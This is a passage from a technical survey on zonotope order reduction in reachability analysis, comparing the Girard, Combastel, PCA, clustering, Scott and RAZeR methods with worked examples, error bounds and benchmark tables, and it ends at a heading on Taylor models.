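To reduce the number of generators by $k$, the method replaces $k+n$ surplus generators with a box, which adds $n$ new ones. The remaining generators stay the same. The new set contains the old one because the box contains every combination of the surplus generators.

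Girard's method scores a generator by its 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) minus its maximum norm (the largest absolute value). A generator along a coordinate axis scores zero regardless of its length, since a box represents it exactly. Combastel's method uses the Euclidean length instead, so it encloses the shortest generators in a box. Both methods need about $nh$ additions and one sort, which is negligible compared with solving a single linear program.

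Take a zonotope in two dimensions with five generators, which the verifier wants to reduce to four:

$$(3,0),\quad (1,2),\quad (0.4,0.2),\quad (-0.1,0.3),\quad (0.3,-0.3).$$

Girard's scores are 0, 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The verifier boxes the $5 - 4 + 2 = 3$ generators with the lowest scores, which are the first, third and fourth. Their absolute values add up to 3.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so the reduced zonotope has generators $(1,2)$, $(0.3,-0.3)$, $(3.5,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$.

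The area of a zonotope in the plane is four times the sum of $|\det(g_i, g_j)|$ over all pairs of generators. The reduction increases the area from 43.12 to 45.4, or about 5 percent. The longest generator goes into the box but causes none of this increase, because it is horizontal.

Combastel's method keeps $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ and replaces the three short generators with their bounding box, which has generators $(0.8,0)$ and $(0,0.8)$. This increases the area by 6.1 percent, to 45.76. Because $(3,0)$ and $(0.8,0)$ are parallel, the verifier can merge them and store three generators instead of four.

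### Choosing a better frame

The coordinate axes are an arbitrary choice. For any invertible matrix $P$, the verifier can express the surplus in terms of the columns of $P$, box it there and map the box back:

$$r = \sum_i |P^{-1} g_i|, \qquad \text{new generators } r_1 p_1, \dots, r_n p_n.$$

The result is a parallelepiped, a box with slanted sides, whose edges are parallel to the columns $p_j$. It contains the surplus for any choice of $P$, so a poor choice makes the over-approximation looser but still sound. The other fast methods differ mainly in how they choose $P$.

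Kopetzki and colleagues introduced the use of principal component analysis to turn the box towards the directions in which the surplus generators are longest. The verifier places the surplus generators in the columns of a matrix $S$, computes the eigenvectors of $SS^\top$, and uses them as the columns of $P$. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the box is rotated but not slanted. The computation takes on the order of $n^2h + n^3$ operations.

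The rotation helps most when the surplus generators lie along a diagonal. For the generators $(1,1)$, $(1,0.8)$ and $(0.8,1)$, the axis-aligned box has an area of 31.36 and the rotated box has an area of 4.48. The zonotope itself has an area of 3.04.

In the five-generator example, however, the rotation increases the area of the whole zonotope from 45.76 to 47.47, even though it slightly reduces the area of the box around the three short generators, from 2.56 to 2.42. The verifier adds this box to the two long generators, and the area of the sum depends on the directions of the box's sides as well as its size. The upright box has one side parallel to $(3,0)$, and the rotated box has none.

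The clustering method groups generators with similar directions and uses one representative of each group as a column of $P$. Since $g$ and $-g$ describe the same segment, the verifier first reverses some generators so that similar ones point the same way. Among the three short generators, $(-0.1,0.3)$ and the reversed $(-0.3,0.3)$ form one group with mean $(-0.2,0.3)$, and $(0.4,0.2)$ is alone in the other. Boxing the three along the directions $(-0.2,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.2)$ gives the generators $(-0.4,0.6)$ and $(0.55,0.275)$, and a total area of 45.16.

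Each round of the usual clustering algorithm compares every generator with the mean of each of the $n$ groups, which takes about $n^2h$ operations. The result can depend on the starting groups. If two means are almost parallel, $P$ is close to singular and the parallelepiped can become very large.

### Absorbing generators into a basis

Scott's method takes $P$ from the zonotope itself. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, a paper on choosing between boxing and absorption during a run, describe it in these steps:

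1. Use Gauss–Jordan elimination to pick $n$ generators that form a basis.
2. Choose which of the other generators to keep and which to remove.
3. Write each generator to be removed as a combination of the basis generators, with coefficients $v_1, \dots, v_n$.
4. Lengthen the $j$-th basis generator by the factor $1 + \sum |v_j|$, where the sum runs over all removed generators.

The sides of the parallelepiped are parallel to generators that the zonotope already has, so they merge with those generators and don't increase their number. The verifier therefore has to approximate only one generator to remove one, whereas with boxing in two dimensions it has to approximate three.

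In the example, take $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ as the basis. The third generator, $(0.4,0.2)$, is one tenth of their sum. Absorbing it lengthens each basis generator by 10 percent, to $(3.3,0)$ and $(1.1,2.2)$, and increases the area by 0.6 percent, to 43.36. Absorbing the fourth generator instead would increase the area by 2.1 percent, and absorbing the fifth would increase it by 2.6 percent.

Absorption works badly if the basis generators are nearly parallel, because the coefficients then become large. Suppose the basis is $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ and the verifier absorbs $(0,0.5)$, which equals $-5$ times the first plus 5 times the second. Both basis generators become six times as long. The zonotope's area grows from 4.4 to 14.4, and its horizontal extent from 4 to 24. An axis-aligned box around the original zonotope also has two generators, but its area is only 4.8.

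The table compares the five reductions of the example. The last column gives the Hausdorff distance, which is how far the farthest point of the reduced zonotope lies from the original zonotope. For Scott's method, the value is for the best of the three choices.

| Method | Generators replaced | New generators | Area | Increase in area | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girard | 1st, 3rd, 4th | (3.5, 0), (0, 0.5) | 45.40 | 5.3% | 0.36 |
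| Combastel | 3rd, 4th, 5th | (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) | 45.76 | 6.1% | 0.57 |
| Principal components | 3rd, 4th, 5th | (0.76, −0.47), (0.36, 0.58) | 47.47 | 10.1% | 0.46 |
| Clustering | 3rd, 4th, 5th | (0.55, 0.275), (−0.4, 0.6) | 45.16 | 4.7% | 0.17 |
| Scott | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | (3.3, 0), (1.1, 2.2) | 43.36 | 0.6% | 0.27 |

Scott's method adds the least area, but clustering stays closest to the original set. The rankings would change with other generators, so the table is not evidence that any one method is better in general.

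### A bound on the error of one reduction

For boxing methods, the verifier can bound the Hausdorff distance using only the surplus generators. Consider a boxed generator $g$ and a point $b$ in its box, so $|b_k| \le |g_k|$ in every coordinate $k$. Let $m$ be the coordinate where $|g_k|$ is largest, and let $t = b_m/g_m$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. The point $tg$ lies on the original segment, agrees with $b$ in coordinate $m$, and differs from $b$ by at most $2|g_k|$ in every other coordinate, so the distance between the two points is at most $2(\|g\|_1 - \|g\|_\infty)$.

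The box around several generators is the Minkowski sum of the boxes around each of them, and the kept generators are the same before and after. The distances therefore add up:

$$d_H \le 2\sum_{i \in S}\left(\|g_i\|_1 - \|g_i\|_\infty\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of boxed generators. This explains Girard's score, because boxing the generators with the lowest scores makes the bound as small as possible.

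The box's centre also belongs to the original surplus, so comparing every point of the box with the centre gives a second bound. The distance is at most the length of the vector $r$ of half-widths, which is at most the sum of the generators' lengths. Combastel's choice minimises that sum.

For Girard's reduction in the example, the first bound is 0.6 and the second is 3.54, compared with a true distance of 0.36. The second bound is loose because it counts the long horizontal generator, which a box represents exactly. For Combastel's reduction, the two bounds are 1.2 and 1.13, and the true distance is 0.57. A verifier can compute both bounds and use the smaller one.

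The error in a single direction $d$ of length 1 has an exact formula. The reduced zonotope extends further than the original by

$$\sum_{i \in S}\left(\sum_k |d_k|\,|g_{ik}| - |d^\top g_i|\right),$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the $k$-th entry of $g_i$. This takes only a few additions, so if the unsafe set is a half-space, the verifier can check before reducing whether the reduction would make the two overlap.

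An error of this kind can have little effect on the area. Suppose states with $x_1 - 2x_2 \ge 8$ are unsafe and the example's zonotope is centred at the origin. The largest value of $x_1 - 2x_2$ over the original zonotope is 7.6, so the set is safe. Scott's reduction adds only 0.6 percent to the area, but it raises this largest value by 7.9 percent, to 8.2, so the verifier can no longer prove safety.

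The effect is stronger for long, thin sets. A rectangle 200 units long and 2 units wide gains 1 percent in area if both short sides move outwards by 1, while the same movement of the long sides doubles the area. If an obstacle stands half a unit beyond one of the short sides, the enlarged rectangle reaches it even though the area has grown by only 1 percent. The units of measurement also affect the Hausdorff distance, and so can change which generators a method treats as surplus and boxes. For example, if one state variable is a position in metres and another an angle in radians, measuring the position in centimetres multiplies its entries by 100. The verifier may need to scale the variables according to how much error is acceptable in each.

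### Reduction as an optimisation problem

The methods so far fix a rule and accept whatever error it gives. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, instead search for the reduced generators that minimise a bound on the Hausdorff distance, measured in the maximum norm. Let $X$ be the matrix of the original generators and $Y$ the smaller matrix of new ones. The problem is

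$$\min \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = Y\Gamma_0, \quad Y = X\Gamma_1 + \Delta,$$

where the absolute values in each row of $\Gamma_0$ and of $\Gamma_1$ add up to at most 1, and those in each row of $\Delta$ add up to at most $\delta$.

The first equation guarantees that the new zonotope contains the old one, because each point $X\xi$ of the old zonotope equals $Y(\Gamma_0\xi)$, and the condition on the rows keeps every entry of $\Gamma_0\xi$ between $-1$ and $1$. The second equation guarantees that the new zonotope fits inside the Minkowski sum of the old one and a box of half-width $\delta$.

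These conditions are sufficient for containment but not necessary, so the method can overlook a good solution. Sadraddini and Tedrake tested how much this matters on more than 10,000 random pairs of zonotopes in three to ten dimensions. For each pair, they compared how far one zonotope could be enlarged before the linear test failed with how far it could be enlarged before an exact test failed. The difference was below 1 percent for nearly 98 percent of the pairs and never exceeded 10 percent. It tended to grow slightly with the dimension, and they expect it may be significant above ten dimensions, where the exact test takes too much computation to run.

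The harder difficulty is the product $Y\Gamma_0$, in which both factors are unknown. This makes the problem non-convex. Sadraddini and Tedrake solve it by repeated linear programming:

1. Start from a random matrix and scale its columns until the zonotope contains the original, then enlarge it by 5 percent.
2. Replace the product by its linear approximation around the current solution.
3. Solve the resulting linear program, allowing each entry of $Y$ to change by at most 0.1.
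4. Repeat from step 2.

They demonstrate the method on a two-dimensional zonotope, reducing its 12 generators to four. The search improves on its starting point but may stop at a local optimum. Since the linear approximation satisfies $X = Y\Gamma_0$ only approximately, a verifier should check containment again for the final $Y$ by solving one more linear program.

According to Sadraddini and Tedrake, the optimisation lets the user choose any number of generators, an advantage over many earlier methods, some of which reach only particular orders. However, it takes much more computation than Girard's method. Reducing the earlier six-dimensional zonotope from 356 generators to 60 involves about 43,000 unknowns in each linear program, while Girard's method needs a few thousand additions and a sort. The optimisation is therefore better suited to a few important reductions, or to calculations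 before the system runs, than to every step of a long analysis.

### How much the choice of method matters

Balakhnov and colleagues compared seven reduction methods on a motorised pendulum that can swing against an elastic wall. Its two state variables are the angle and the angular velocity. They had already designed a controller as a sequence of zonotopes, one for each time step. For each step, they moved the zonotope forward under four plant models with different parameter values, enclosed the four results in one zonotope, and reduced it with each method. They compared the zonotope's area before and after each reduction.

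| Method | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Girard, Combastel, principal components and two volume-minimising methods | 0.673% | 1.995% |
| Scott | 0.674% | 1.995% |
| ReaZOR | 0.675% | 1.981% |

The differences are too small to matter in practice, but the choice of method may still matter in other tests, because this one favours agreement. It uses one system with two state variables, and it gives every method the same zonotope at each step, so a method's own error never enters its next reduction.

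The generators to be removed were probably also very short. Balakhnov and colleagues enclose two zonotopes with $m$ generators each in one with $2m + 1$, so enclosing the zonotopes from all four models takes $4m + 3$ generators. More than half of these are differences between corresponding generators or centres under different models, which are short if the models are similar. If the removed generators are very short, any reasonable way of enclosing them in a box enlarges the zonotope only slightly.

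The seventh method, ReaZOR, is Balakhnov and colleagues' own. It chooses generators by their position in the matrix rather than by their size. It replaces the last ones with a box that encloses them, puts the box at the front and moves the generators it keeps to the back, where the next reduction will box them. Because this involves no sorting, the reduction can be part of a convex optimisation problem that also designs the controller. The reduction also leaves a block of generators along the axes, so a box-shaped disturbance added afterwards merges with them and does not raise the order.

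Their illustration begins with the generators $(4,4)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$. The method replaces the last three with their bounding box, whose generators $(4,0)$ and $(0,3)$ it places ahead of $(4,4)$ and $(2,1)$. After a disturbance adds the generator $(1,1)$, the second reduction replaces everything except $(4,0)$ and $(0,3)$ with a bounding box. The result is an axis-aligned box with half-widths 11 and 9 and an area of 396, while the exact zonotope with all six generators has an area of 132. The two reductions remove all information about the diagonal shape, although the same method's mean error in the pendulum test was within 0.002 percentage points of the best.

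In a neural feedback loop, it also matters when the verifier reduces the zonotope. Inside the network, the verifier must store both the state and the outputs of the current layer. With six state variables and a layer of 50 neurons, this zonotope has 56 dimensions, and every boxing reduction introduces 56 new generators. After the plant has moved to the next state, only the six state variables remain, so a reduction at that point is much more effective. Once a reduction removes a factor, the verifier can no longer use it to determine which initial states lead to a given later state. A verifier that needs to trace unsafe states back to initial states should therefore keep the initial set's generators out of the reduction.

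### Constrained zonotopes

The equations of a constrained zonotope complicate generator reduction. Kousik, Dai and Gao (2021) note that they require different reduction strategies in *Ellipsotopes*, a paper on a set representation that combines ellipsoids and zonotopes.

A verifier can still use the ordinary methods by stacking the matrix $F$ of the equations $F\xi = b$ under the generator matrix $G$, and $-b$ under the centre $c$. This gives a plain zonotope in $n + n_c$ dimensions, where $n_c$ is the number of equations. A state $x$ is in the constrained zonotope exactly when $(x, 0)$ is in the stacked one, so any enclosure of the stacked zonotope gives an enclosure of the original set.

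The stacked zonotope generally needs at least $n + n_c$ generators to span its space, so removing generators alone soon reaches a limit. For example, Zhang and Xu's triangle relaxation adds four factors and three equations per neuron. With two state variables and 100 unstable neurons, one step turns a starting box into a set with 402 factors and 300 equations, and no reduction of the stacked zonotope can go below 302 generators. Merging parallel generators exactly also fails here, because the neurons' columns in $F$ differ even if their columns in $G$ are parallel. To make the representation much smaller, the verifier has to remove equations as well.

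The usual method is the substitution described for hybrid zonotopes, which removes a generator and an equation together but loses the limits on one factor. Raghuraman and Koeln test in advance whether this loss could enlarge the set. They use interval arithmetic to compute the range that the equation allows for the factor when the other factors vary over their own ranges. If that range lies within $[-1,1]$, the remaining constraints already imply the lost limits and the removal is exact.

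They illustrate the test with the square $-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$ inside a larger diamond. Their formula for the intersection gives four generators and two equations, although the intersection is the square itself. Two exact removals reduce this representation to two generators and no equations. They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen zonotopes in place of the square. The diamond contained the zonotope in 45 cases, and the procedure found the simple form in all 45. The test can miss redundancy in other sets, since interval arithmetic ignores how the factors depend on each other.

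If no factor passes the test, the verifier has to accept a larger set. The pentagon from the beginning, with an area of $6\tfrac13$, shows how much depends on the choice. Its single equation is $3\xi_1 + 5\xi_2 + 5.5\xi_3 = -2.5$, and solving it for each factor in turn gives three different zonotopes:

| Factor removed | Range allowed by the equation | Area of the result | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|
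| $\xi_3$ | −1.91 to 1 | 8 | 26% |
| $\xi_2$ | −2.2 to 1.2 | 8.8 | 39% |
| $\xi_1$ | −4.33 to 2.67 | 14.67 | 132% |

Removing $\xi_3$ restores the uncut parallelogram. The increase is larger the further the range extends beyond $[-1,1]$, so using the range to choose which factor to remove takes little computation. Raghuraman and Koeln use the range in the same way when they compute a reduced inner approximation of a constrained zonotope. *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff, 2025) studies inner approximation for plain zonotopes.

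This reduction takes more computation than reducing a plain zonotope. Raghuraman and Koeln count on the order of $n_c n_g^2$ operations to run the test and remove one generator and one equation, where $n_g$ is the number of generators and $n_c$ the number of equations. For the set with 402 generators and 300 equations, this is about 48 million operations. After 50 steps without reduction, the set would have 20,000 generators and 15,000 equations, and the same removal would take about six trillion. Reducing a little at every step therefore takes much less computation than reducing a large set at the end.

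In *A Novel and Efficient Order Reduction for both Constrained Convex Generators and Constrained Zonotopes*, Rego and Silvestre describe the same problem for observers, programs that estimate a running system's state from measurements. An observer has to finish the reduction before the next measurement arrives, so it must keep few enough generators and constraints to meet that deadline.

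## Reduction error over many steps

How much error a reduction causes depends on what the loop does to the added states in later steps. The verifier also reduces the set again in those steps, which can add more states.

### How the error accumulates

Suppose reduction is the only source of error. Let $e(k)$ be the Hausdorff distance between the computed set and the exact one after $k$ steps, $r$ the most that one reduction can add to it, and $m$ the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. In the worst case,

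$$e(k+1) = m\,e(k) + r, \qquad e(k) = r\,\frac{m^k - 1}{m - 1} \quad \text{if } e(0) = 0 \text{ and } m \ne 1.$$

For an affine plant with a ReLU controller, $m$ is the largest norm of $A + BK_i$, where $K_i$ is the matrix of the network's $i$-th affine piece.

With $r = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the total error is about 0.1 for $m = 0.9$, 0.5 for $m = 1$ and 11.6 for $m = 1.1$. Precision matters most early in an expanding loop, because all the later steps stretch the error added by the early reductions. For $m = 1.1$, the first ten reductions cause 62 percent of the final error. For $m = 0.9$, the last ten cause 65 percent, so precision matters most late in a contracting loop.

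The recursion can be far too pessimistic because it applies the worst-case stretch at every step. For example, the matrix with rows $(0.9, 1)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ shrinks every state towards zero in the long run, but a single step can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.53. With this value of $m$, the recursion gives an error bound of about 32 million after 50 steps. Adding up the effect of the matrix's powers on each step's error instead gives at most 1.1.

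It can also be too optimistic, because $r$ is rarely constant. Suppose a plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at every step and the verifier boxes the set after each rotation. Rotation preserves distances, so $m = 1$, and the true set after ten steps is the original square in its original position. But each boxing makes the stored square $\sqrt2$ times as wide, so after ten steps it is 32 times as wide as the original. This is the wrapping effect again. Each boxing adds an error proportional to the current size of the set, so the error grows exponentially.

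The reduction with the smaller error now may have the larger error one step later. Suppose one reduction pushes the boundary out by 0.1 horizontally and another pushes it out by 0.15 vertically. If the next step doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, the first error becomes 0.2 and the second 0.075.

### Fixing the error instead of the order

Most reduction methods take the number of generators as given and accept the resulting error. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, do the reverse. At each step, their verifier sorts the generators by Girard's score and boxes as many as it can while the following bound stays below a limit:

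$$d_H \le 2\left\|\sum_{i \in S} \hat g_i\right\|_2.$$

Here $S$ is the set of boxed generators, and $\hat g_i$ contains the absolute values of $g_i$ with the largest one set to zero. For Girard's reduction of the earlier five-generator zonotope, this bound is 0.45, compared with 0.6 for the simpler sum of scores. The verifier has to use bounds because computing the exact distance between two zonotopes is NP-hard, as Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues point out in an extended version of *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*. They add bounds that are better for random zonotopes, but find that the bound above does well in reachability analysis, where boxing and box-shaped errors leave many generators close to the axes.

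The limit is 0.05 percent of the diagonal of the set's bounding box, or 0.02 percent for polynomial zonotopes. The five-generator zonotope has a diagonal of 11.1, so its limit is 0.0056. Boxing its fourth generator alone would introduce an error of 0.2, far above the limit, so the verifier would keep all five generators and let the order rise.

The same algorithm also tunes the time step, the number of terms in the series for the matrix exponential, and whether to include quadratic terms when approximating the plant. The time step is closely tied to reduction. A long step makes the linearisation error large, while short steps require more reductions. The verifier estimates the set's size $s$ with a recursion of the same form as the one for $e$:

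$$s_{j+1} = (1 + 2\zeta)(p\,s_j + a).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the permitted fraction, $p$ is the factor by which the plant scales the set in one step, and $a$ is the size of the linearisation error. With $\zeta = 0.0005$, reduction multiplies the size by at most 1.001 per step. If every reduction reached this bound, the reductions together would multiply the size by 2.7 over 1,000 steps and by 148 over 5,000.

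To choose a time step, the verifier evaluates this estimate for a series of candidates, each 10 percent shorter than the one before, until the estimate starts to rise. For a jet-engine model, it starts at 0.0226 seconds and chooses 0.0071 seconds for the first step. The estimate is only a guide, because $p$ comes from the determinant of the plant's matrix, which measures how volumes change. A plant that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has $p = 1$, even though errors in the first direction grow. The computed set remains sound even when a poor estimate leads to a poor time step.

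Wetzlinger and colleagues ran the algorithm on nine systems, once with linearisation and zonotopes and once with quadratic approximation and polynomial zonotopes. The table shows five of these systems. Tightness is the width of a box around the end states of 1,000 simulations, divided by the width of the computed set, for the variable where this ratio is smallest. A value of 1 would mean that the computed set is no wider than the box in any variable.

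| System | State variables | Zonotopes: highest order | Zonotopes: tightness | Polynomial zonotopes: highest order | Polynomial zonotopes: tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 16 | 0.19 | 60 | 0.57 |
| Roessler | 3 | 10 | 0.17 | 20 | 0.56 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 5 | 10 | 0.88 | 107 | 0.98 |
| Biological model | 7 | 45 | 0.71 | 182 | 0.92 |
| Genetic model | 9 | 6 | 0.80 | 28 | 0.93 |

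Across all nine systems, the zonotope runs took 0.5 to 3.7 seconds and the polynomial runs took 1.5 to 14.1 seconds. The low values for the van der Pol and Roessler systems are mainly due to linearisation, which does not suit strongly nonlinear plants, so a better reduction method would not have helped much.

The adaptation is clearest in a model of an algal bloom, whose trajectories turn sharply between 10.6 and 11.6 seconds. The verifier takes very short steps there and increases the order, which never exceeds 20. It then lengthens the steps and drops to a few generators for the remaining 88 seconds. The final set was about as tight as those from several tools that experts had tuned by hand, but it had nearly seven times the volume of the tightest one.

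None of these systems has a neural controller. A neural feedback loop allows less choice of time step, because the control input changes at every sampling instant. The verifier can divide a control period into shorter steps, but no step can extend past the next sampling instant.

The limit also applies to each reduction separately and does not bound their total error. For linear plants, *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) proves that the overall error stays below a user-set value, provided that the verifier may skip the reduction at any step. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) divides the permitted error between the time steps and the reductions. Giving the reductions a larger share requires shorter time steps, which produce more generators, but it also allows more generators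 to be removed.

### Choosing a method at every step

The adaptive algorithm varies how much the verifier reduces but always does so by boxing. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, vary the method. Whenever the zonotope exceeds a size limit, their program chooses between Girard's, Combastel's and Scott's methods and principal components:

1. Try each of the four methods on the current zonotope.
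2. Move the results one step forward, compare them with a copy that has never been reduced in this look-ahead, and keep the best four.
3. Apply each of the four methods to each of these, and repeat until the sequences cover five steps.
4. Apply the first method of the best sequence, discard the rest, and start again at the next step.

Keeping only four sequences avoids examining all $4^5 = 1{,}024$. The comparison squares the difference between the two bounding boxes' half-widths in each variable and adds the results. Any sequence of sound reductions is sound, so a bad choice can only make the set looser.

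The application is runtime monitoring, in which a program tracks a single run and uses a zonotope to represent measurement error. The test system is a simulated five-joint robot arm with a forbidden region. A false alarm occurs if the zonotope enlarged by reduction overlaps the region but the unreduced one does not. The table gives medians over 20 runs for one size limit.

| Method | Squared error | False alarms |
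|---|---|---|
| Girard | $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 32.6% |
| Combastel | $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29.7% |
| Principal components | 0.14 | 62.1% |
| Scott | $7.6 \times 10^{7}$ | 39.7% |
| Best method for the current decision only | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.96% |
| Five-step search with predicted measurements | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.78% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from switching between methods. Choosing the best method for the current decision reduces false alarms from 29.7 to 1.96 percent, and planning five steps ahead lowers them to 1.78 percent. The five-step search was more accurate in 107 of 140 comparisons, so looking further ahead does help, but the gain is small.

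The five-step search chooses Scott's method 86 percent of the time, even though that method has by far the largest error when used alone. Krsmanović and colleagues suggest that an occasional reduction by Girard's method or principal components restores a well-shaped set of generators, and that Scott's method can then absorb other generators into this set with little loss. This fits the earlier example, where absorption into two nearly parallel generators made a set six times as wide.

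The search takes too long on some embedded computers, so they also trained a small neural network to imitate it. A single network gave 5.1 percent false alarms, and a vote among three networks, with a short search when they disagreed, reduced this to 1.79 percent.

These results don't transfer directly to reachability analysis, because a monitor receives new measurements throughout the run, while a verifier has only the initial set and the model. But the verifier can compute the next step's linear map instead of predicting it from measurements.

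### Boxing or absorbing each generator

RAZeR uses this map to decide for each generator separately. Let $M$ be the linear map of the next step, $G^*$ the matrix of basis generators in Scott's method, and $v = (G^*)^{-1}g$ the coefficients of a generator $g$ in that basis. Krsmanović and colleagues define the costs of boxing and absorbing $g$ as

$$\gamma^{\text{box}}(g) = \big\||M||g|\big\|_1 - \|Mg\|_1, \qquad \gamma^{\text{abs}}(g) = \big\||MG^*||v|\big\|_1 - \|Mg\|_1.$$

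For each generator, the verifier compares how much boxing it and absorbing it would each increase the half-widths of the bounding box after the next step, summed over all variables. It absorbs every generator for which boxing would cause the larger increase. If there are still too many generators, it uses Girard's method to box some of those it didn't absorb.

Take the five-generator zonotope again, with $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ as the basis, and suppose the next step is a 45-degree turn.

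| Generator | Boxing cost | Absorption cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.14 | Absorb |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.35 | Box |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.42 | 0.64 | Box |

If the limit is four generators, only the first of these three needs to be absorbed. Girard's method would still box three generators. Before the turn, neither reduction changes the bounding box, so both appear lossless by that measure. After the turn, the half-widths of the exact set add up to 8.49. Absorption raises this sum by 1.7 percent and Girard's method by 5 percent.

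For a given basis, boxing or absorbing each generator, whichever adds less error, adds no more error in total than boxing all of them or absorbing all of them. This guarantee covers only one step, and it does not cover the final boxing because Girard's score does not depend on $M$.

The verifier can use the same formulas to choose reductions for a particular safety property. If it replaces $M$ by the normal vector of an unsafe half-space, the boxing error becomes the directional error discussed for single reductions. The verifier then selects reductions that add little in the direction of the unsafe states.

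Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven nonlinear scenarios at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, for a total of 44 runs. RAZeR completed all of them, Girard's method 43, Combastel's 39, principal components 18 and Scott's 9. In the other runs, the sets grew until the analysis failed. RAZeR took about 10 percent longer on average than the methods it was compared with. The table gives the final tightness values for three scenarios, where smaller values mean tighter sets. LALO-W05 models enzyme activity.

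| Scenario | Order | Girard | Combastel | Principal components | Scott | RAZeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roessler | 3 | 24.8 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 8.63 |
| Roessler | 20 | 3.59 | 8.97 | Failed | Failed | 3.56 |
| LALO-W05 | 3 | 1.69 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 1.35 |
| LALO-W05 | 20 | 0.0605 | 0.124 | Failed | Failed | 0.0418 |
| JET | 3 | Failed | Failed | 0.105 | 0.0276 | 0.159 |
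| JET | 20 | 0.0269 | 0.0738 | 0.0252 | 0.0269 | 0.0319 |

The choice of method matters most when the order is low. For the Roessler system, RAZeR's set is about a third as wide as Girard's at order 3 but less than 1 percent narrower at order 20. Leaving aside ROBE and JET, where RAZeR did worse than other methods, it improves on the best fixed method at order 20 by about 4 percent or less in eight of the nine scenarios. A verifier that can handle 20 generators per state variable would usually lose little by keeping Girard's method.

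On ROBE at order 3, RAZeR's value was 0.0188, compared with 0.0025 for Combastel's method. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute the poor results on ROBE and JET to inaccurate predictions of the next map. Results from a second version of RAZeR, intended for monitors for which the next map is unavailable, support this explanation. This version absorbs a generator if the immediate absorption cost is below a fixed fraction of the generator's 1-norm. With a fraction of 0.1, it reached 0.0012 on ROBE and 0.043 on JET at order 3. On LALO-W05, it was four times as tight as the main version, which predicts one step ahead, at order 3, but looser at order 20.

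This test measures tightness mainly by the sum of the half-widths of the bounding box at the final step. This sum cannot show excess along a diagonal or at earlier steps, and it depends on the units of the state variables. RAZeR is also designed to keep this same sum small one step ahead, so a test based on volume or on proving a safety property would be more independent.

The paper mentions neural network verification as an application, but all eleven of its scenarios are nonlinear plants without a neural controller. In a neural feedback loop, the next map is $A + BK_i$ if the whole set lies in one affine region of the controller. If the set extends over several regions, there is no single next map, and a verifier would have to use an approximation, such as the map at the set's centre. The ROBE and JET results suggest that this approximation could work badly, but a test would be needed to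 show how often.

### Avoiding the sum

For a linear plant, the verifier can avoid reduction error by never storing the Minkowski sum. The support function $\rho_X(\ell)$ is the largest value of $\ell^\top x$ over a set $X$. To prove that the loop stays out of the half-space $\ell^\top x \ge g$, the verifier only needs to show that this value is below $g$. Sums and linear maps of sets are easy to handle in this form:

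$$\rho_{X \oplus Y}(\ell) = \rho_X(\ell) + \rho_Y(\ell), \qquad \rho_{MX}(\ell) = \rho_X(M^\top\ell).$$

If the plant is $x_{t+1} = \Phi x_t + v_t$ and each $v_t$ lies in a set $V$, applying these rules $k$ times gives

$$\rho_{R_k}(\ell) = \rho_{X_0}\big((\Phi^\top)^k\ell\big) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_V\big((\Phi^\top)^j\ell\big).$$

The verifier stores a running total for each direction instead of a growing list of generators. With six state variables and a disturbance box, a zonotope has 306 generators after 50 steps, while a single half-space needs one running total. For the turning square, the formula gives the correct half-width of 1 after ten steps, whereas repeated boxing gives 32.

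*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combines this with time steps that depend on the safety property. The verifier tries a long step, halves it if the set would touch the unsafe region, and later tries longer steps again. On a heat model with 200 state variables, it needed 28 steps and 0.18 seconds, while a fixed-step method needed 20,000 steps and 4.7 seconds. On a model with 578 variables, it took 2.6 seconds, while an older method that also uses support functions, but with fixed steps, took 688 seconds. Since both methods avoid the sums, the difference must come mainly from the longer steps.

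The verifier still uses some order reduction before the analysis starts, because it builds zonotopes for step lengths that double each time using sums and convex hulls. The results apply only to the chosen safety property, so a new property requires a new run.

Bjørn and colleagues treat only linear plants, and their method does not apply directly to a neural feedback loop because the rule for $\rho_{MX}$ requires the same linear map for every state in the set. A ReLU controller applies different maps in different regions, so the verifier has to maximise $\ell^\top x$ over all the pieces, as Entesari and Fazlyab do. The rule becomes exact again once the whole set enters an affine region that it never leaves. From that step on, the verifier can check each half-space without further reduction.

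## Limiting the size of Taylor models

A Taylor model describes each state variable by a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval, the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. The verifier fixes a maximum degree in advance and moves all higher-degree terms into the remainder, which makes the remainder wider. The polynomial therefore has a limited number of terms however many steps the analysis covers, and the remainder always takes two numbers.

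### Taylor model arithmetic

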